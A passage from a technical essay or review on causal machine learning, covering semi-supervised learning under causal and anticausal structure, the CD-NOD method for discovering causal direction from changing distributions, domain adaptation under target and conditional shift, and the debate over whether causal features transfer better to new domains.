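Many prediction problems involve both. A doctor diagnoses a disease from risk factors, which may cause it, and from symptoms, which it causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues extended the argument to this case. Let C be the risk factors, Y the disease and S the symptoms. The distribution of risk factors alone is still uninformative, but

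P(S | C) = Σ P(S | Y, C) P(Y | C), summed over the values of Y,

contains both of the mechanisms needed for a diagnosis. A method should therefore look for clusters in the symptoms *given* the risk factors, and not in all the features together. If a symptom is almost a copy of the disease label, an unlabeled patient is nearly as informative as a labeled one.

One of their methods fits a separate function from causes to effects for each label. It finds the unlabeled point closest to one of the functions, gives it that function's label, refits the functions and repeats. With 10 or 20 labeled examples, this was more accurate than logistic regression trained only on the labeled data, on all three simulated data sets and both medical ones. On the heart disease data, accuracy rose from 53% to 72%.

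Other results make the comparison less favorable to the new method. A standard semi-supervised method that ignored the causal structure reached 75% on the heart disease data. On the diabetes data, the new method reached 66%, while another of their causal models, trained only on labeled examples, reached 67%. Some of the improvement over logistic regression may come from using a better model and not from the unlabeled data.

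In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) simulated data from seven causal graphs, with 40 labeled and 10,000 unlabeled examples for each. When all features were causes of the label, the eight semi-supervised methods they report changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.2 percentage points. This fits the prediction, but there was little to gain, because even labeling all 10,000 examples would have added only 4.8 points.

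When all features were effects of the label, labeling all the data would have added 9.0 points. The best method gained 3.3 points from unlabeled data, and most of the others gained less than 1 or lost points. The largest gain, 22.1 of a possible 27.7 points, came from a method that Moore and colleagues designed to use the causal graph. The graph in that case contained causes of the label, effects of it, and other causes of those effects.

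In the simulations, that method was given the true graph. On real data, Moore and colleagues did not know the full graph, and for a breast cancer data set they used a relative of GES to find the relevant features. With 10 labeled examples, their better method gained about 2 points on both that data set and one of cell measurements. The standard deviations across 100 random splits were 3 and 7 points.

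## Changing distributions as evidence about causes and as a problem for prediction

The argument about unlabeled data assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, but pooled data often come from several. This makes prediction harder, though it can make causes easier to find, because a change in one part of a system works a little like an unplanned experiment.

### How changes reveal a causal direction

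Take flu as the cause and fever as the effect. The share of people with flu varies from winter to winter, and so does the share of flu cases with a fever, because strains differ. Suppose that 10% of people without flu have a fever every winter, and that four winters look like this:

| Flu prevalence | Fever among flu cases | Fever in the population | Flu among people with fever |
|---|---|---|---|
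| 10% | 40% | 13% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 17% | 47% |
| 40% | 40% | 22% | 73% |
| 40% | 80% | 38% | 84% |

The first two columns describe the cause and the mechanism, and knowing one doesn't help guess the other. The last two describe the same winters in the direction from effect to cause, and they rise together. Someone who didn't know which variable was the cause could infer it from this difference. A single winter would not be enough, because it provides only one value per column. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* that the independence of cause and mechanism is very hard to test if neither ever changes.

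Their method, CD-NOD, extends the PC algorithm to changing data. Three of the essay's four authors helped develop it, and earlier versions date from 2015 and 2017. Ordinary methods can go wrong on merged data. Suppose Y = 0.3X + E in one data set and Y = 0.7X + E in another of the same size, with the same distribution of X. A line fitted to the merged data has a slope of 0.5, so its errors are E − 0.2X in the first set and E + 0.2X in the second. The spread of the errors depends on X, so a test based on a functional model would wrongly reject X as the cause. If a hidden condition changes over time and affects two variables, they are dependent in the merged data, and PC may wrongly join them with a line in its graph.

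CD-NOD therefore adds the time, or the index of the data set, as an extra variable C. C stands in for unmeasured conditions that change with it and is not itself a real cause. The method then looks for variables that remain dependent on C whichever other variables one conditions on, because their mechanisms must have changed. Next, it removes the line between any two variables that are independent given some of the others, which may include C. This gets rid of lines that exist only because two variables drift together.

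CD-NOD then determines the arrowheads. If only flu prevalence changes, fever depends on the winter, but not once we know who has flu, so the order must be winter → flu → fever. If only the fever rate among flu cases changes, having flu is independent of the winter while fever depends on both, so flu must again cause fever. If both change, as in the table, CD-NOD measures how closely changes in the supposed cause track changes in the supposed mechanism for each direction, and picks the direction with the weaker relation. If the relation is strong both ways, it doesn't choose a direction and infers a hidden common cause. The basic rule for two variables, like many programs for functional models, picks a direction however small the difference.

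In its last step, CD-NOD estimates what drives the change. It summarizes each changing mechanism at each point in time with a few numbers, often just one, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. Plotting these numbers over time shows when the mechanism changed and how fast.

CD-NOD does not restrict the form of the mechanisms, so it can find directions even in the linear Gaussian case, where functional models fail. But it requires any hidden common cause to be constant within each data set or vary smoothly over time. Economic policy may meet this requirement, since it is the same for every company on a given day, but patients' genes do not, because they differ between people in the same hospital. If a confounder of that kind has a fixed distribution, CD-NOD can still determine the direction when only one of the two mechanisms changes, but not when both do. The method is also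 slow, because the time for each independence test grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

In simulations with six variables, CD-NOD detected between 89% and 96% of the changing mechanisms, with few false alarms. Huang and colleagues then applied it to the daily returns of ten large Hong Kong stocks from October 2006 to August 2010. It found changing mechanisms for five of them, all in finance, property or utilities. PC without the time variable drew five additional lines, four of which joined a finance stock to a property stock. The estimated changes cluster around July 2007, shortly before the active phase of the financial crisis, and around two later dates. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about the later dates.)

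The timing seems more convincing than the arrows, because nobody knows the true causal graph of these stocks. Huang and colleagues could only check the arrows against background knowledge, such as which company owns part of which. They also suggest that the US market may influence Hong Kong through the large banks. If the US market also affects several stocks directly, it is a hidden common cause that jumps from day to day, which the method's assumption rules out.

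### Correcting a predictor for a shift

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed transportability theory to determine when one can use data from one population to work out a relation in a new one. According to Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, the theory assumes that one knows the causal graph and which variables the change in population affects directly.

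Zhang had already worked on a narrower problem in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). In that problem, the learner has labeled examples from the old setting but only features from the new one, and the label Y causes the features X. Between the settings, P(Y) can change alone (target shift), P(X | Y) can change alone (conditional shift), or both can change (generalized target shift).

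To see how one corrects for target shift, take the second winter in the table as the training data. Flu prevalence is 10%, and fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of other people. In a new population nobody has a diagnosis, but 38% have a fever. If only the prevalence p has changed, then

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.38,

so p is 40%. One can now reuse the training data by giving each flu case a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and everyone else a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The probability that a person with a fever has flu was 0.08/0.17 = 47% in the old population and is 0.32/0.38 = 84% in the new one. A classifier trained on the weighted data would learn the new figure without a single new diagnosis.

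This depends on what we assume changed. Suppose that flu prevalence is still 10%, but another infection has raised the fever rate among people without flu to 33%. The overall fever rate is again 38%, so fever data alone can't distinguish this situation from the previous one, but here only 21% of people with a fever have flu.

With images or other complicated features, one can't solve a single equation for the prevalence. The 2013 method instead weights the training examples so that their features as a whole resemble the new ones, without estimating either distribution explicitly.

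If P(X | Y) can change in any way, unlabeled data do not determine the new relation between X and Y. The 2013 paper therefore also considers a restricted case, the location-scale shift, in which the distribution of the features for each label may move and stretch but otherwise keeps its shape. Suppose temperatures in the training data cluster around 36.8 °C for people without flu and 38.8 °C for people with it. In a new clinic, the clusters are at 37.3 °C and 39.3 °C, and the upper one contains 40% of the patients. The obvious explanation is that the clinic's thermometers read half a degree too high and that 40% of the patients have flu. One would then add half a degree to the training temperatures and reweight the cases as before. But if the clusters have the same shape, the data don't strictly rule out that the people with flu are now in the lower one, so a further assumption is needed.

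In two tests on remote-sensing images, correcting for both kinds of change cut the classification error from 20.73% to 11.96% and from 26.36% to 13.56%. Correcting for target shift alone barely helped, presumably because the main problem was that the same type of ground looked different in the new images, not that some types had become more common. The gains are large, but they come from only two tests of one kind.

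### Learning what changes

The 2013 method takes the causal direction from background knowledge. Magliacane and colleagues avoid this by looking for features whose relation to the label stays the same in the new setting. In their example, X1 causes Y, Y causes X3, and a drug affects X1 and X3 directly. X3 predicts Y better in the training data, but only the relation between X1 and Y stays the same under the drug, so a predictor should use X1. They don't need to know the graph in advance, but they assume that the new setting has no direct effect on Y, which excludes the flu outbreak above.

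Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, join the two halves of the essay. They apply an adapted version of CD-NOD to several labeled data sets to learn a graph that shows which factors of the distribution change. Each changing factor has a parameter that is constant within a data set but differs between data sets. The method uses the labeled sets to learn how these parameters vary, then uses the unlabeled features in the new setting to estimate their new values and predict the labels. It only has to adapt the mechanisms of the label and of its direct effects in the graph, because everything else cancels out of the prediction formula.

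Even if the new features don't fully determine the parameters, past variation can narrow them down. Suppose that X = Y + E and that the variances of Y and E can both change. The new data give us only the variance of X, which is their sum. But if we know from past data which values each variance usually takes, we can still make an informed guess about how to divide the sum.

The learned graph doesn't have to be causal. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, patients go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. Across the clinics, P(symptoms) changes while P(disease | symptoms) stays the same, so the useful graph has an arrow from symptoms to disease, even though disease causes symptoms. The essay asks which causal information helps learning. For adaptation, one needs to know which factors change and whether they change together. One can read this from the causal graph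 if there are no confounders and no biased sampling, but otherwise the graph can be misleading.

The clearest result comes from locating a device in a hallway from its Wi-Fi signals. Signal strengths drift over time, and the task was to train on two periods and predict which of 19 positions the device was in during a third. The method was right 71%, 85% and 83% of the time in the three periods, while the best alternative for each was right 44% to 49% of the time. On blood cells from different patients, it was only about one percentage point better than an ordinary neural network trained on the pooled data.

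The method also did much better than the alternatives on two of three digit-recognition tasks, but for those tasks Zhang and colleagues assumed that the label causes the image instead of learning the graph. In the Wi-Fi experiment they did learn a graph, but from only two labeled periods. With two periods, one can detect that a factor changes but can hardly tell whether two factors change independently, because any two quantities that both change once are perfectly correlated. The method probably succeeded more because it modeled the drift than because it found causal directions.

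### Do causal features transfer better?

A simpler way to use causal knowledge is to predict a label only from its causes, because the relation between them should hold when other parts of the system change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, income or hospital mortality. They used published research and expert advice to select features that almost certainly cause the label, plus a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. They trained about 42,000 models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on others.

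In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margins of error, in both the old and new groups. The causal models did not lose less accuracy than these models when applied to a new group. Dropping or adding single features, to allow for mistakes in how the features were sorted, barely changed the conclusion.

Some of this is unsurprising, since the strictly causal sets were tiny, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models using these sets did little more than predict the most common answer. But models using the wider sets, which were often almost as large as the full sets, also did no better than those using the full sets.

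The study tests domain generalization, which means predicting in a new setting without any data from it, using only the strategy of discarding features that aren't causes. The essay is about domain adaptation, where unlabeled data from the new setting are available, and its main examples are anticausal. It recommends neither domain generalization nor discarding non-causal features. One of Nastl and Hardt's results fits the essay. In all five tasks with features that were plausibly effects of the target, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new groups.

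Other results fit less well with the essay's broader claim that causal knowledge helps learning. In the eight tasks that allowed the comparison, special-purpose causal methods never outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm found causes of the target in only 4 of 14 tasks. In one of those four, it listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

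Nastl and Hardt write that their findings don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that causal features do best in the worst case, when the other variables can change by any amount. They suggest that real shifts are milder. They also offer a simple explanation: if the new data are a reweighted version of the old, the best classifier stays the same. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. In the flu example, the weights depend on the label, and the best guess for a person with a fever changes from "no flu" to "flu".

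In August 2025, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the causal features in the study were often the unstable ones. In three of the data sets with the largest gaps, they found many features labeled causal, such as race in the income data, whose relation to the target changed a lot between groups. Many of the other features had stable relations to the target. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders, so the study did not meet the conditions under which the theory predicts an advantage.

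This is a fair account of why the causal models did worse, but Nastl and Hardt had already said that the theory's assumptions probably fail in such data. The theory also becomes hard to refute if any unstable feature can be called wrongly labeled. Machlanski and colleagues do show a case where the causal feature predicts better, but they use simulated data in which the effect of the other features reverses completely. These "non-causal" features help determine the outcome in the equation that generates the data, so they look more like causes with an unstable effect. Nastl and Hardt had asked for a real data set in which causal features do better, and the reply does not include one.

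In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) develop the explanation based on hidden confounders. If the distribution of a confounder U of X and Y differs between settings, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change at once. In their simulated example, Y rises with X within every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. Giving the model summary statistics of X for each setting, such as the mean, corrects the sign of the slope. Adding a feature that carries information about U improves the predictions further, even though that feature doesn't cause Y. This would explain why extra features help. Computing the summary statistics requires data on X from the new setting, so this remedy is closer to the adaptation the essay describes than to generalization without new data.

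The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The slides for it, *When Shifts Happen*, compare five methods on the three sets of features defined by Nastl and Hardt. With boosted decision trees, accuracy in new settings was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. For three of the other four methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. The slides give no margins of error, but most of the gain seems to come from probable causes that the causal set leaves out, and little from features that are clearly not causes. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same conference, argues that boosting handles shifts in hidden confounders better than other approaches do.

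The essay's two open problems, finding causes efficiently and knowing which causal information is useful, are also connected. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, a paper from May 2026, studies the set of features that makes all others redundant for predicting a label: its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In simulations, models that used only the true set often predicted substantially better than models that used every feature, especially when there were many features and few of them mattered. Sets found by causal discovery rarely did. Discovery methods are designed to recover the causal graph, not to predict well, and wrongly leaving out a feature and wrongly including one affect prediction very differently. The methods also ran out of computing time before reaching the large problems where the true set would have helped most.
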